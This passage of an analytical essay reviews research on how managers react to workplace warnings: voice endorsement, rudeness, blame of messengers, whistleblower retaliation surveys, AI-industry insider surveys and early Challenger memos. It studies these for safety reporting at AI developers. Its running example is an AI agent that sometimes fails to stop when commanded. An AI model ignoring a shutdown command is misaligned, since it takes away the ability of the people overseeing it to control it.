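The gap in endorsement was not statistically significant, but the other two gaps were. On these figures, pointing out harm lowered the students' opinion of the employee more than it lowered their opinion of the idea.

The pattern did not repeat in a second scenario, about a ban on bags at a student dance marathon, where the statistical tests showed gaps in endorsement and performance but not in liking. The reporting is also unreliable. For this scenario, Cheung and Liu give the same averages, 4.75 and 4.45, for both endorsement and performance. The endorsement figures cannot be right, because when they divide the same students another way, they report averages of 5.08 and 4.86, and no overall average could fit both pairs. They acknowledge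 that their sample was small and consisted of students. The study gives a reason to look for a penalty for bringing up harm, but it is not a reliable measure of how large that penalty is.

Prohibitive voice, as Cheung and Liu describe it, also comes without a solution, so the students may have been reacting to that. *When Are They More Likely to Listen?* (Li, 2017) describes an experiment by Whiting and others that varied this separately, using videos of employees speaking up. Viewers thought better of the message and of the employee's performance when the employee offered a solution. They also preferred messages that came early in the process, which puts safety testers at a disadvantage because they often can't find a fault until a system is nearly finished.

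Nieberle and Fladerer therefore advise employees who point out harm to suggest an improvement as well. But *Mixed Messages* (2022), by Burris and colleagues, reports five studies, including a survey of managers and a field study in a hospital, in which managers were more likely to endorse wholly promotive or wholly prohibitive messages than messages that mixed the two. Burris and colleagues attribute this to unmixed messages being easier to process. They also found that unmixed messages had this advantage only when they suited the manager's outlook, so a manager who concentrates on avoiding losses would respond better to a warning about harm.

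The engineer can probably follow both pieces of advice. Holding the release is a remedy for the fault and serves the same purpose as reporting it. A proposal to rebuild the company's whole testing system would distract the manager from the fault and could wait for another message.

*Promotive and Prohibitive Ethical Voice* (Chen and Treviño, 2022) reports a survey and two experiments on how colleagues react to employees who raise ethical issues. Suggestions for doing better inspired colleagues, who then spoke in support. Objections to something unethical sometimes made colleagues feel threatened, which reduced their support, but also inspired them, which increased it. An engineer who objects to a release on ethical grounds could therefore gain the support of some colleagues and alarm others.

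Pointing out harm is also hard on the person who does it. MacMillan and colleagues (2020) note that employees consider it particularly risky and may keep quiet unless they feel sure they won't suffer for it. Nieberle and Fladerer cite two studies that followed employees over time and found that pointing out harm left them more drained, while suggesting improvements left them less drained. Drained employees then tended to speak up less. A company could therefore receive fewer warnings even if it never punished employees for giving them.

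### Anger and rudeness

An insult could make the manager angry and therefore less likely to give the warning a fair hearing. Li cites an experiment by Gino and Schweitzer in which people who were angry about an earlier, separate event gave less weight to advice. If anger about something unrelated can do that, anger at the adviser plausibly can too. But Li points out that people in advice experiments need advice or have asked for it, whereas an employee's warning is unrequested and comes from someone junior. Both differences seem likely to make a manager more defensive.

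Managers endorse suggestions less when they see them as rude or threatening, according to Nieberle and Fladerer's review. But whether a message seems rude depends partly on the listener. A manager who hates the idea of a delay may find an engineer's polite message rude because they already dislike its content.

Rudeness may also make it harder to think. Riskin and colleagues (2015) tested this in *The Impact of Rudeness on Medical Team Performance*, a randomised trial with 24 teams from neonatal intensive care units. Each team treated a simulated premature baby who was rapidly getting sicker from a bowel disease. A visiting expert made mildly rude remarks to some teams and neutral remarks to the others. Judges who didn't know which teams had heard the rude remarks then scored videos of the sessions. The teams that heard them scored 2.6 for diagnosis and 2.8 for carrying out procedures, compared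 with 3.2 and 3.3 for the other teams. They also shared less information and asked for help less often, which seemed to explain much of the difference.

This trial is unusually valuable because the baby had a particular illness, so the judges could assess whether the teams got things right. Most research on voice measures only whether a manager approves. But the rude expert was not warning anyone, and the remarks were unrelated to how well the teams were working. The trial therefore shows that rudeness can impair the work of skilled people under pressure, but not that they would misjudge a correct warning because it was rude. A rude warning at least directs attention to the problem, which might offset some of the harm.

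If rudeness does use up a manager's attention, research on employees speaking up suggests that the manager would be less likely to accept the warning. Nieberle and Fladerer report that managers are more likely to endorse a suggestion when they put more mental effort into processing it. Li argues that managers whose self-control is exhausted avoid that effort, stay with the existing plan and look for evidence that supports it, especially when they doubt the employee's expertise. At an AI company, the existing plan is usually to release the model. An insult sent to a tired manager on Wednesday night would then make Thursday's release more likely, even if the manager bore the engineer no grudge.

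A manager who accepts a warning can still discourage the next one by looking angry. *Endorsing voice behavior can be as devastating as rejecting it* (Guzman, Tempesta Fernández and Hamstra, 2025) reports two experiments in which a manager endorsed the participant's idea while looking angry, happy or neutral. Participants who faced the angry manager felt less safe and were less inclined to speak up again. In the second experiment, they felt as unsafe as people whose idea the manager had rejected outright. So if a manager postpones the release but is visibly furious about the insulting message, the engineer may not give another warning.

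Rudeness can also hide the speaker's good intentions. XJTLU's *Why some employee voice is heard while other voices are ignored* (2026) describes research on employees who speak up partly for their own benefit, and concludes that they do better if they show goodwill and competence and connect their concerns to the team's. The engineer shows competence by reporting four failures in fifty runs. But accusing the manager of caring more about the date than about safety makes the engineer's goodwill hard to see, and might lead the manager to look for a selfish motive.

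### From bus routes to AI releases

The suggestions in these studies are mostly modest ones about meetings, software or bus routes. A company can change a bad bus route after a month, but releasing a dangerous model could be irreversible, and higher stakes might change how much wording matters. A manager who understands that the danger is catastrophic may ignore an insult and focus on the test results. Or the manager may find the claim so frightening, or have so much to lose by accepting it, that they use any rudeness as an excuse to dismiss it. Experiments on low-stakes suggestions can't show which reaction is more likely.

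Another difference is the effort and money needed to act on a warning. According to Nieberle and Fladerer, managers are more likely to endorse ideas that are important but take little effort to carry out. Delaying a frontier model takes a great deal of both effort and money, so many safety warnings have a disadvantage that better wording can't remove. *Antecedents of voice endorsement* (2023), a review of 53 articles, sorts the influences on endorsement into five groups, including the speaker and the idea, so phrasing is only a small part of what an employee has to consider.

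The studies also count approval as success, though some suggestions deserve rejection. Li acknowledges that it would be a disaster if managers always did what employees suggested. Suppose a manager receives 100 warnings, of which 10 concern real problems, and investigates 40% of them without being able to tell which are real. Gentler wording raises this to 60%. The manager now catches 6 real problems instead of 4, but also investigates 18 more false alarms and is no better at telling the two apart.

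Whether that is an improvement depends on the stakes. The gentler wording leads to 20 extra inquiries and prevents 2 missed problems, so it is better if missing a problem is more than ten times as bad as making an extra inquiry. That may well not be true of a suggestion about meetings, but it is almost certainly true of a fault that stops people from switching off an AI agent. An increase in mere approval could therefore be useful at an AI developer.

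Finally, most experiments present a single message from a stranger. Nieberle and Fladerer criticise the research for neglecting how often and how an employee has spoken up before. An AI researcher may have argued about safety with the same manager for two years, in a company used to blunt technical debate, and the manager may hardly notice one more harsh message. The audience varies too. Managers prefer to hear concerns one to one, according to Maryland Smith's *Have Something To Say?* (2021), so wording that a manager would forgive in private could cause a fight in a company-wide channel.

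## Experiments on who gives a warning, and in front of whom

The manager may hold the warning against the engineer because it is bad news, however well it is worded. The manager may also react to being challenged by a subordinate, or to being challenged in front of colleagues.

### Disliking the bearer of bad news

*Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reports eleven experiments on whether people dislike someone who merely passes on bad news. In the first, a research assistant drew a number from a hat, and participants won an extra $2 depending on whether it was odd or even. The assistant handed the number to a colleague, who read it out. The colleague had no influence over the draw, but losers rated the colleague as less likeable than winners did.

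*“Shooting the messenger” is a psychological reality* (Warren, 2019) describes how John and colleagues used an imagined hospital appointment to test whether losing had simply put people in a bad mood with everyone. One nurse told the patient whether a skin biopsy showed cancer, and a second nurse was there to schedule a follow-up. Bad news made participants like the first nurse less, but not the second. A separate experiment showed that the effect differs from people's irritation at hearing something they disagree with.

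John and colleagues think people dislike messengers partly because they want to make sense of chance events, and the messenger is the nearest person to blame. "A key part of generating an explanation for an event is assignment of blame," they write, as quoted in Associations Now's *How to Bear (and Be the Bearer of) Bad News* (2019). In support of this, they found that bad news made people want an explanation, and that strengthening this desire made people dislike messengers more. Surprise also increased the dislike. Participants who imagined a three-hour flight delay gave the airline employee who announced it especially low ratings if another plane had taken their departure slot.

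People can blame a messenger even when it makes no sense. In another experiment, participants could win 50 cents by guessing whether the main headline in the next day's Wall Street Journal would have an odd or even number of words. Those who guessed wrong thought the researcher who told them so had been hoping they would lose. But people who already dislike someone may invent a bad motive afterwards, so John and colleagues tested whether suspicion causes dislike by varying the messenger's motives directly in the last two experiments. Participants who knew the messenger meant well disliked the messenger less.

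MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Simple Way to Make Giving Feedback Easier* advises people to state their good intentions before they criticise. jdt's *The Bearer of Bad News* reports that participants still gave low ratings to messengers who apologised or expressed empathy. An engineer giving a warning might do better to begin with "I want this release to succeed" than with "I'm sorry to bring this up", if the manager believes it.

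The engineer, though, went looking for the fault and is asking for a delay, so the manager has more reason to blame the engineer than someone who lost a draw has to blame the person who announced the result. A fault that appears on Wednesday is also an unpleasant surprise. Telling the manager on Monday that the stop command still needs testing might make the bad news easier to accept.

### Whether dislike leads to disbelief

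John and colleagues mainly measured how much participants liked the messenger, and their results are consistent with participants fully believing the message. Participants who lost the draw had no reason to resent the messenger unless they believed they had lost. However, Warren notes that in one of the studies people also judged bearers of bad news to be less competent, which could make them doubt a claim they can't check. John and colleagues worry that patients may reject useful advice from a doctor they dislike. That is plausible, but low likeability ratings don't show that it happens.

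*Fret not thyself* reports an experiment comparing reactions to a sender who was neutral, disagreed calmly, was mildly angry or was fully angry. People rated the angry sender 0.43 standard deviations less likeable and 0.79 less competent than the one who disagreed calmly. The four senders did not differ significantly in how persuasive they were, but with only about 150 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on persuasion.

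Mentioning danger can make a speaker seem more competent. In *Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence*, Boyer and Parren (2015) gave people pairs of almost identical texts that differed in one sentence. One author's sentence mentioned a danger, such as leeches on a trek through the Amazon, while the other's was either neutral or negative without mentioning danger. Participants then chose which author seemed more competent or answered "Don't know".

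| Text | Other author's sentence | Chose the author who mentioned danger | Chose the other author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon trek | Neutral | 73.0% | 21.6% |
| Computer program | Neutral | 68.5% | 26.1% |
| Wildebeest stew | Neutral | 55.9% | 40.5% |
| Amazon trek | Negative | 71.3% | 24.8% |
| Computer program | Negative | 72.9% | 24.0% |
| Wildebeest stew | Negative | 60.5% | 34.9% |

The lower half of the table suggests that danger matters in itself, since both authors said something negative. The first stew result is weaker than it looks. Boyer and Parren compared each percentage with the one-third expected if people chose randomly among three answers, but hardly anyone chose "Don't know". Of the rest, 62 people chose one answer and 45 chose the other, a gap that could be due to chance. In a further experiment, the preference disappeared for two products whose paired sentences seemed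 about equally dangerous.

The listeners in these experiments were in a different position from those in John and colleagues' experiments, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Someone who reads about leeches can easily take precautions, whereas someone who has lost a draw can do nothing about it. The manager can avoid the danger, but only by giving up Thursday's release. A board member with no personal interest in the date might react more like Boyer and Parren's readers, and think better of the engineer for finding the fault.

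### Challenging the manager

A warning usually asks the manager to change a decision as well as to absorb bad news. Burris (2012), in *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up*, compared challenging voice, which aims to change accepted policies or practices, with supportive voice, which defends them. Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication* summarises the three studies:

- In a survey of 281 restaurant store managers and their supervisors, those who spoke up in challenging ways tended to have worse performance ratings, and those who spoke up supportively had better ones.
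- In an experiment, 45 business students and working professionals played the role of a manager and read what an employee had said. They considered a challenging employee less loyal, more threatening and a poorer performer than a supportive one, and were less likely to accept the employee's ideas.
- In the third study, 51 teams of four undergraduates planned how to supply a new music department in a small chain of bookstores. Members who challenged more tended to get less endorsement and lower performance ratings from their leaders.

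The experiment with 45 participants, though small, could show that challenging people causes low ratings, which the survey alone could not. Unlike the messenger experiments, it also found a penalty for the idea itself. Participants may have preferred the easier option rather than disbelieved the challenger, since accepting a supportive employee's idea generally means carrying on as before, while accepting a challenger's idea means changing something.

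NC State University's *Why Do Leaders Like Bootlickers* (2025) describes a field study and a scenario experiment in which leaders tended to find employees who challenged them more threatening and to empower them less. Leaders felt less threatened when the employee also helped them. An engineer who has been helping the manager meet a release date may therefore get a better hearing. However, a company could not sensibly rely on this for safety testing, because a tester who needs the manager's goodwill has a reason to find fewer faults.

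In a field study, Fast, Burris and Bartel (2014) found that managers who doubted their competence for the role asked employees for less input, and that their employees spoke up less. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers lowered some participants' confidence in their managerial ability. Those participants were less interested in asking for input, thought worse of an employee who spoke up and were less willing to use the employee's idea. Defensiveness about their own ability explained these reactions.

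This is awkward for the engineer, because an insecure manager may need the warning most. It also means a poor reception is weak evidence that the engineer chose the wrong words, since another manager might have accepted the same message. A company can help by giving testers a second person to report to.

### In front of an audience

If the engineer posts the warning in a company-wide channel, everyone can see that the manager nearly released an agent that doesn't always stop. Isaakyan and colleagues (2021) compared concerns and ideas that employees raised in front of others with ones they raised privately. Managers were less likely to endorse the public ones because they threatened the managers' image. The setting mattered less when the manager and the employee had a good relationship, perhaps because the manager was less inclined to see a public comment as an attack.

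If an employee speaks to the manager alone first, as the obvious advice recommends, a manager who wants to ignore the warning can do so without anyone noticing. A public message also reaches people who could overrule the manager or repeat the test, so a delay is possible without the manager's endorsement. Research on public and private voice has found that employees who generally speak up in public are more able to change their group or organisation in the long run. This may be partly because influential people feel freer to speak in public, so an unknown engineer may not get the same result.

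*Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee manager relationships*, from the University of Notre Dame, indicates that employees who are close to their managers often keep concerns to themselves, and that the managers often reject the concerns they do hear. This is compatible with the findings of Isaakyan and colleagues, since friendship could make a public challenge less embarrassing without making a warning about risk welcome. Most employees in the Notre Dame research thought it important to frame things positively for a manager, but only about a third of managers said they preferred this. Half said they considered the speaker's strengths and weaknesses instead. People often misjudge what influences them, so the managers' answers are better evidence of how they see themselves than of how they decide.

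How similar the employee and the manager are may also affect which arguments work. *What's in a word?* (Schreurs, Hamstra and Davidson, 2019) reports three experiments, the first with 106 professionals who had worked as supervisors. These supervisors were more receptive to arguments about how to carry out a suggestion when the employee seemed similar to them, and to arguments about why it was worthwhile when the employee seemed different. An engineer with much the same background as the manager could therefore explain how the team would rerun the tests by Monday, while one who has little in common with the manager might do better to begin with why people must be able to stop the agent.

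### Status, expertise and past accuracy

Schreurs and colleagues cite earlier research in which trustworthiness and status increased endorsement, and *Say it as it is* found that credibility was one of the conditions under which directness helped. However, Burris's research on bookstore teams gives a reason to doubt that a recognised expert can safely challenge a manager.

According to a New York Times article quoted on ExpertFile's *Ethan Burris*, Burris picked one team member at random, told that person that the bookstore's inventory system was flawed and gave them data on a better one. When women challenged the old system, team leaders saw them as less loyal and were less likely to act on their suggestions. Leaders discounted the women's suggestions even when the whole team knew that one member had unique information. Because Burris assigned the information at random, the women who received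 it were no less able than other members. They were like an engineer who is the only person to have read the logs. But the participants were students who had received their expertise minutes earlier, and a researcher with years of respected work may get more deference.

Listeners may also consider whether the expert belongs to their group. *Shooting the messenger* (2013), which is unrelated to the work of the same title by John and colleagues, examined criticism of a group. People resist such criticism more when it comes from an outsider, and the study found that they rejected outside critics regardless of how good the argument was. A product team might see a safety researcher from another department as an outsider, and would be even more likely to see an external evaluator such as METR that way. If so, the safety team could ask a respected member of the product team to check the logs and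 present the result.

*The Bi-directional Relationship* (Collins et al., 2018) found that people judge a claim by its source and also revise their view of the source based on the claim. An unexpected claim makes the source seem less reliable, which makes the claim less convincing. This is reasonable up to a point, since surprising claims are more often mistaken. But it puts safety researchers at a disadvantage, because their warnings are most useful when they contain something the company did not expect.

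Past accuracy ought to matter more than any of this, since a listener needs to know how often a speaker's warnings turn out to be right. However, participants in the experiments by John, Burris and Boyer judged messengers, challengers and authors without any record of their earlier warnings. The experiments therefore can't show how much a good record would have offset the penalties, or how many false alarms would have cancelled that benefit.

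### When bringing bad news is the job

Participants disliked the nurse who gave the biopsy result and the airline employee who announced the delay, even though both were doing their jobs. A job title may therefore not protect a safety researcher from suspicion, although colleagues have less reason to suspect malice when they know the company pays the researcher to look for faults. Knowledge of good motives did reduce dislike, so a role may help more if colleagues understand its purpose as well as its duties. However, the experiments did not test how people react to someone who regularly brings them bad news.

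The best evidence on speaking up repeatedly comes from ordinary workplaces. Queen's University's *Why employees hesitate to speak up at work* describes research in which managers and peers thought more highly of employees who regularly made high-quality contributions, and considered them more worthy of promotion. This was true however often the employees spoke up, and whether or not the rater liked them. Employees who often raised low-quality ideas got worse ratings from their peers. Speaking up often therefore doesn't seem to damage a reputation by itself.

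That is encouraging for a careful safety researcher, but a high-quality warning can still be a false alarm. The engineer could report the four failures clearly and propose a sensible test, then learn that a fault in the logging software had produced them. Colleagues might admire the work and still take the next warning less seriously. The Queen's research concerns the employee's reputation, so it doesn't rule this out.

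A record of false alarms can also be misleading. Suppose the company wants to hear about any fault with at least a 5% chance of being real, and a tester reports 20 unrelated faults that each have exactly that chance. Even though the tester followed the company's rule perfectly, there is about a 36% chance (0.95^20) that all 20 are false alarms. The tester would have to raise about 60 such warnings before an unbroken run of false alarms became less than 5% likely, so a manager who loses patience after ten is punishing the tester for bad luck.

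The tester could guard against this by writing down the estimated chance with each warning. Colleagues could then check whether about one in twenty of the 5% warnings proved real, instead of remembering only that most did not. They would need to count faults that the team fixed before release as real, because a successful warning may otherwise look like a false alarm.

A written list would also help a researcher and their manager agree on how often the researcher has raised a concern. *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard* (2013) reports that employees fare worse when they think they speak up more than their manager thinks they do. A safety researcher may feel that this is the tenth warning about the stop command, while the manager remembers two. The researcher then sounds exasperated, and the manager can't see why.

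None of these studies followed one listener through a long series of warnings whose accuracy the researchers knew, so they don't show whether a manager believes a specialist's tenth accurate warning less than the first. Researchers could test this by giving managers a series of reports from the same tester, fixing in advance how many were correct, and letting the managers pay for an inquiry after each one. If managers stopped paying while the tester's accuracy stayed the same, repetition would be making them trust the tester less than they should.

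## Surveys and case samples on silence and retaliation

Most participants in these experiments, unlike engineers at AI companies, had no job at risk. An engineer who expects punishment may say nothing, however politely the warning could be worded. Surveys and collections of cases give some idea of how often people stay silent and how often they suffer for speaking up, but the results depend heavily on whom the researchers count.

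### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers. One list is on Wikipedia and the other is from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that works with whistleblowers. The cases span 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. Beri and Baker typically spent 1.5 to 3 hours per case filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work.

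| What happened to the whistleblower | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Retaliation of any kind | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Harm to career | 43–57% |
| Little or no effect on career | 23–40% |
| Benefit to career | 17–30% |

The figures are ranges because some information is missing. Seventeen of the 30 certainly suffered retaliation and three others may have, so the true number in the sample is between 17 and 20.

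An engineer can't use these numbers to estimate how likely retaliation is. Beri and Baker warn that their sample contains only famous cases in which the warning succeeded. Drawing cases at random makes the 30 representative of the two lists, but not of everyone who gives a warning. Retaliation also helps make a case famous. Suppose 1,000 employees give warnings and 200 suffer retaliation. If 6% of those 200 become well known and 1% of the other 800 do, the lists will contain 12 people who suffered retaliation and 8 who did not. A researcher who studied the lists would find a retaliation rate of 60%, when the real rate was 20%.

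The 67% figure could also be too low. A company that punishes someone early and severely may prevent the warning from succeeding, and then the case never reaches a list.

Half of the 30 whistleblowers made their first report inside the organisation and half outside, but at least 83% made their last report to an outsider. The sample probably makes internal reporting look less effective than it is, because an employee whose company quietly fixes the problem after the first internal report doesn't end up on a list of notable whistleblowers. Beri and Baker point out that broader research has also found whistleblowers reporting further outside the organisation with each attempt, but they offer no similar check on the retaliation rate.

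At least a third of the 30 seemed to act partly out of a grudge, yet all 30 reports succeeded. This counts against dismissing a warning because the sender is bitter. However, the sample includes no failed reports, so it can't show how often bitter people are wrong.

### What ordinary employees report

A survey of employees in general avoids selecting for famous cases. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *2023 Global Business Ethics Survey Report* (2023) covers 75,495 employees in 42 countries, surveyed through an online panel between August 2022 and January 2023. The median across countries was 65% for employees who had seen misconduct in the past year, 72% for those of them who had reported it, and 46% for those reporting it who believed they had suffered retaliation.

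The three medians may come from different countries, but applied to 1,000 employees they imply that about 650 see misconduct, 468 report it and 182 stay silent. Of those who report it, 215 believe they suffered for it. The rate of perceived retaliation could therefore be given as 46% of those who reported misconduct, 33% of those who saw it or 22% of all employees.

Much of the disagreement between surveys comes from which group each percentage describes. The *Global Integrity Report*, a 2024 survey by the accounting firm EY, found that only 16% of employees had faced retaliation or seen someone else suffer for reporting misconduct. But that appears to be a share of all employees, including those who never had anything to report, so the fairer comparison is with 22%.

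The survey by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative measures perceived retaliation. Exclusion is the form employees perceive most often, and it is easy to imagine or hide. An employee whose colleagues stop inviting them to meetings may wrongly blame an earlier report, and one who loses a promotion in a closed discussion may never learn why.

The results also vary widely. The American rate was 22% in 2013, 44% in the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018), 71% in 2020 and 53% in 2022. Workplaces probably did not change that much in nine years. The organisation has changed its methods and used several outside firms to collect its data, which may account for some of the variation. Differences between countries are just as large, from 30% in Brazil to 74% in India.

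Estimates of how many people stay silent vary too. Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025), which draws on 1.2 million responses from employees of 98 companies, reports that half of those who witness misconduct don't report it, compared with 28% in the median country above. An earlier Ethisphere report, which EY cites, found that 93% of employees said they would report misconduct but only 50% of those who had seen it did so, so people evidently overestimate how likely they are to report.

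The share of employees who say they have seen misconduct depends on how the question is worded. A survey of over 12,000 employees in 16 countries found that 25% had been aware of misconduct or illegal activity in the past year, according to The Star's *Ethical misconduct at work is not always reported* (2024). The Ethics & Compliance Initiative found 65% when it asked about 26 specific types of misconduct, which probably reminded people of minor incidents. Many of those incidents must have been far less serious than an AI agent ignoring a stop command. A manager may also react differently to a report about someone's expenses than to one that would delay a release.

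Seniority doesn't seem to stop people from keeping quiet about misconduct. In EY's survey, 43% of board members had kept a concern about misconduct to themselves in the past two years, compared with 19% of employees. The gap may only reflect that board members learn of more misconduct. Still, an employee who takes a safety concern to the board may find that its members don't feel free to speak.

### What AI staff say

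Nobody appears to have published a survey of comparable size covering frontier developers. The best available evidence comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports concerned insiders and campaigns for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. *AI Companies*, the open letter for that campaign, reports that many of the current and former insiders AIWI interviewed did not know about their company's internal reporting system or did not understand it. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing or would be a trap.

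One insider expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. A former insider said that managers were automatically told who had attended training on internal whistleblowing. If so, an employee could attract suspicion just by learning how to report something.

The expectation of subtle penalties is plausible because it matches the exclusion that employees elsewhere describe. But it is an expectation rather than a report of actual penalties, and AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed. AIWI's work is supporting whistleblowers, so it is also more likely to meet people who distrust their employers.

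In *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, gave early figures from a survey of insiders. Among respondents at companies that say they have a whistleblowing policy, 55% did not know it existed. Over 90% of respondents could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers, and none were confident that the government would understand or act on a report. About half had little confidence that they could judge whether a risk was serious.

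AIWI sent the survey through its own network and later publicly called for responses. People who answer such a call are probably more worried than their colleagues, so the results may exaggerate distrust. They are also likely to know more about whistleblowing, so the results may understate ignorance of the official channels. The margin of error depends on the number of respondents. If 11 people out of 20 had not heard of a policy, the margin would be about 22 percentage points either way, compared with 3 points for 550 out of 1,000. Koch said that a small sample might explain why junior staff seemed surer of their judgement than a senior safety employee did.

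If the finding on policies is even roughly right, careful wording can help only to a limited extent, because an engineer who knows of no other channel has to either persuade the manager, who may have the most to lose from a delay, or go outside the company.

An anonymous survey that AIWI developed with Coventry University may provide better figures. It is aimed at staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and screens out impostors with questions that only insiders could easily answer. The survey was still open in June 2026. AIWI has promised a report, but no results had appeared by early December.

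AIWI's *AI and tech whistleblowers stories* (March 2026) covers six named cases and 16 anonymous ones, chosen from more than 70. AIWI says every named case had an impact on the company, but it counts greater public scrutiny as an impact, and the collection is unlikely to include warnings that nobody noticed. According to AIWI, three of the six named people founded organisations, one still works for the company they criticised, and one won two legal cases but cannot find work.

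AIWI's newsletter implies that all six tried internal channels first, but its case list describes only four as doing so and the other two as going straight to outsiders. AIWI also cites official figures showing that about three-quarters of people who won whistleblower awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, had first raised the matter internally. In Beri and Baker's sample, half had. All three groups consist largely of people whose warnings eventually got attention, so none shows what most employees do.

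All 16 anonymous disclosures in AIWI's sample reached the public through journalists, whereas only 4 of Beri and Baker's 30 whistleblowers sought anonymity. This difference doesn't show that AI staff are more frightened, because Beri and Baker started from lists of famous names while AIWI looked for anonymous reports in the news. AI staff may well be more frightened, but showing it would take other evidence. Anonymity also doesn't protect people completely, since two of the four whistleblowers who sought it later lost it.

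A much more alarming number circulated in October 2026. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 82% of AI workers had stayed silent about a concern in an internal meeting, according to research by Movchan Agency, a marketing firm. The number is worth little unless we know how many people the firm asked, how it found them and what it counted as an AI worker.

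The question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so a headline figure about safety could include someone who once kept quiet about a chatbot's spelling mistakes. Staying silent in a single meeting was enough to be counted, which makes 82% less surprising than it sounds. The question also asked only about silence that "felt professionally risky", so it missed people who stayed silent because they thought nobody would act.

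### Fear and futility

Employees may stay silent because they fear punishment or because speaking up seems futile. *Encouraging Voice Over Time*, Rosen's review for practitioners, cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Hao and colleagues as evidence that apathy may be more common than fear. Other research in the review suggests that employees who doubt they can change anything come to see speaking up as pointless.

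Many people both fear retaliation and doubt that anyone will act on their report. Personnel Today's *Hotlines fail to quell concerns over whistleblowing at global businesses* reports that EY's respondents often feared that their employer would ignore them and that their careers would suffer. Some of AIWI's insiders had the same two worries. In Beri and Baker's sample, 13 whistleblowers had feared retaliation and 12 had doubted that anyone would act. Those totals are too close to rank the two reasons, especially since the evidence was unclear in 12 cases for fear and 13 for doubt. The sample also includes only people who spoke up, so it can't show which worry keeps most people silent.

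The distinction matters because fear and futility need different remedies. Suppose an engineer speaks up only if

p × B > r × C

where p is the chance that the warning changes the decision, B is how much the engineer values that change, r is the chance of retaliation and C is what retaliation would cost. In the invented example below, B is 100 and C is 40.

| Engineer's situation | p × B | r × C | Result |
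|---|---|---|---|
| Frightened (p = 10%, r = 50%) | 10 | 20 | Silent |
| Frightened, with better protection (r = 20%) | 10 | 8 | Speaks |
| Discouraged (p = 2%, r = 20%) | 2 | 8 | Silent |
| Discouraged, with better protection (r = 8%) | 2 | 3.2 | Silent |
| Discouraged, but the company starts acting on warnings (p = 10%, r = 20%) | 10 | 8 | Speaks |

Better protection is enough to get the frightened engineer to speak up. To persuade the discouraged engineer, the company would have to reduce the chance of retaliation below 5%, and it would do better to show that warnings sometimes change decisions. A company that only strengthens its ban on retaliation may therefore find that some engineers stay silent.

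Not every warning deserves action, so a company also needs to reject some without discouraging the people who gave them. Rosen recommends telling employees what happened to their ideas. When managers explain a rejection considerately, employees feel safer about speaking up again. In the engineer's case, the manager could explain which test result would justify a delay. That would also make it harder for the manager to ignore such a result later.

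An engineer who fears causing offence can perhaps reduce that risk by writing more gently, but gentler wording does little for one who thinks warnings are futile because their last three polite ones were ignored. That engineer may give up, go to an outsider or write something much harsher. Some harsh warnings could therefore result from earlier ones being ignored, even if the manager remembers ignoring the engineer because of the harsh tone.

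### No questions about tone

None of these surveys appears to measure how a person worded a report. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative tracks pressure to break rules, observed misconduct, reporting and retaliation. Beri and Baker describe seven groups of fields, covering matters such as the whistleblower's motives and relationship with the organisation, but none on tone. AIWI's survey with Coventry University covers awareness of concerns, barriers to speaking up, disclosure channels and how concerns are evaluated. Tone isn't a listed topic, though respondents might mention it under the last of these.

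The 46% figure therefore cannot show whether blunt employees suffer more retaliation than tactful ones. Asking about tone would help only a little, because neither the employees nor their managers would judge the wording impartially.

Companies have better evidence in their own files. Reporting lines often keep the original message, and personnel records show whether the sender later left or missed a promotion. Large-scale research is possible: a 2020 George Washington University study, cited by AIWI, analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 American companies. It found that companies with more internal reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits, but it concerned the number of reports, not their tone. Researchers with access to the messages could rate their tone before learning what happened to the senders, then compare blunt and gentle reports of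 similar problems. They would still miss warnings that engineers gave managers in conversation.

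## Accident inquiries: warnings whose outcome is known

After a fatal accident, investigators often publish the kind of internal warnings that AI developers keep private, and question the people who received them. The records are especially full for the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

### Eight years of memos about a seal

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the boosters under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Engineers at both organisations had warned bluntly about the joints. Their warnings appear in the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*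 and in Dunar and Waring's *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter of NASA's history of Marshall.

| Date | From and to | Wording | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1978 | Miller and Ray, Marshall engineers, to the booster motor's chief engineer | Needs "most urgent attention" to prevent "catastrophic failure" | Managers kept the design, citing successful test firings |
| January 1979 | Miller and Ray to the chief engineer and the project manager | "Completely unacceptable" | Managers kept the design |
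| 31 July 1985 | Roger Boisjoly, Thiokol engineer, to Thiokol's vice president of engineering | "A catastrophe of the highest order" | Thiokol set up a task force in August |
| 1 October 1985 | Robert Ebeling, Thiokol manager, to Thiokol's project director | "HELP!" and "This is a red flag" | Delays continued |

In his memo, Boisjoly called the company's position on the joints mistaken and predicted loss of life, but he insulted nobody. He wrote in his notebook that an attempt to form a team on 19 July had "virtually failed", whereas the memo "finally got some response" (Online Ethics Center's *Pre-Disaster Background*). But the team had only five full-time engineers at a company of 2,500, and tests it requested in September had still not taken place by mid-January.

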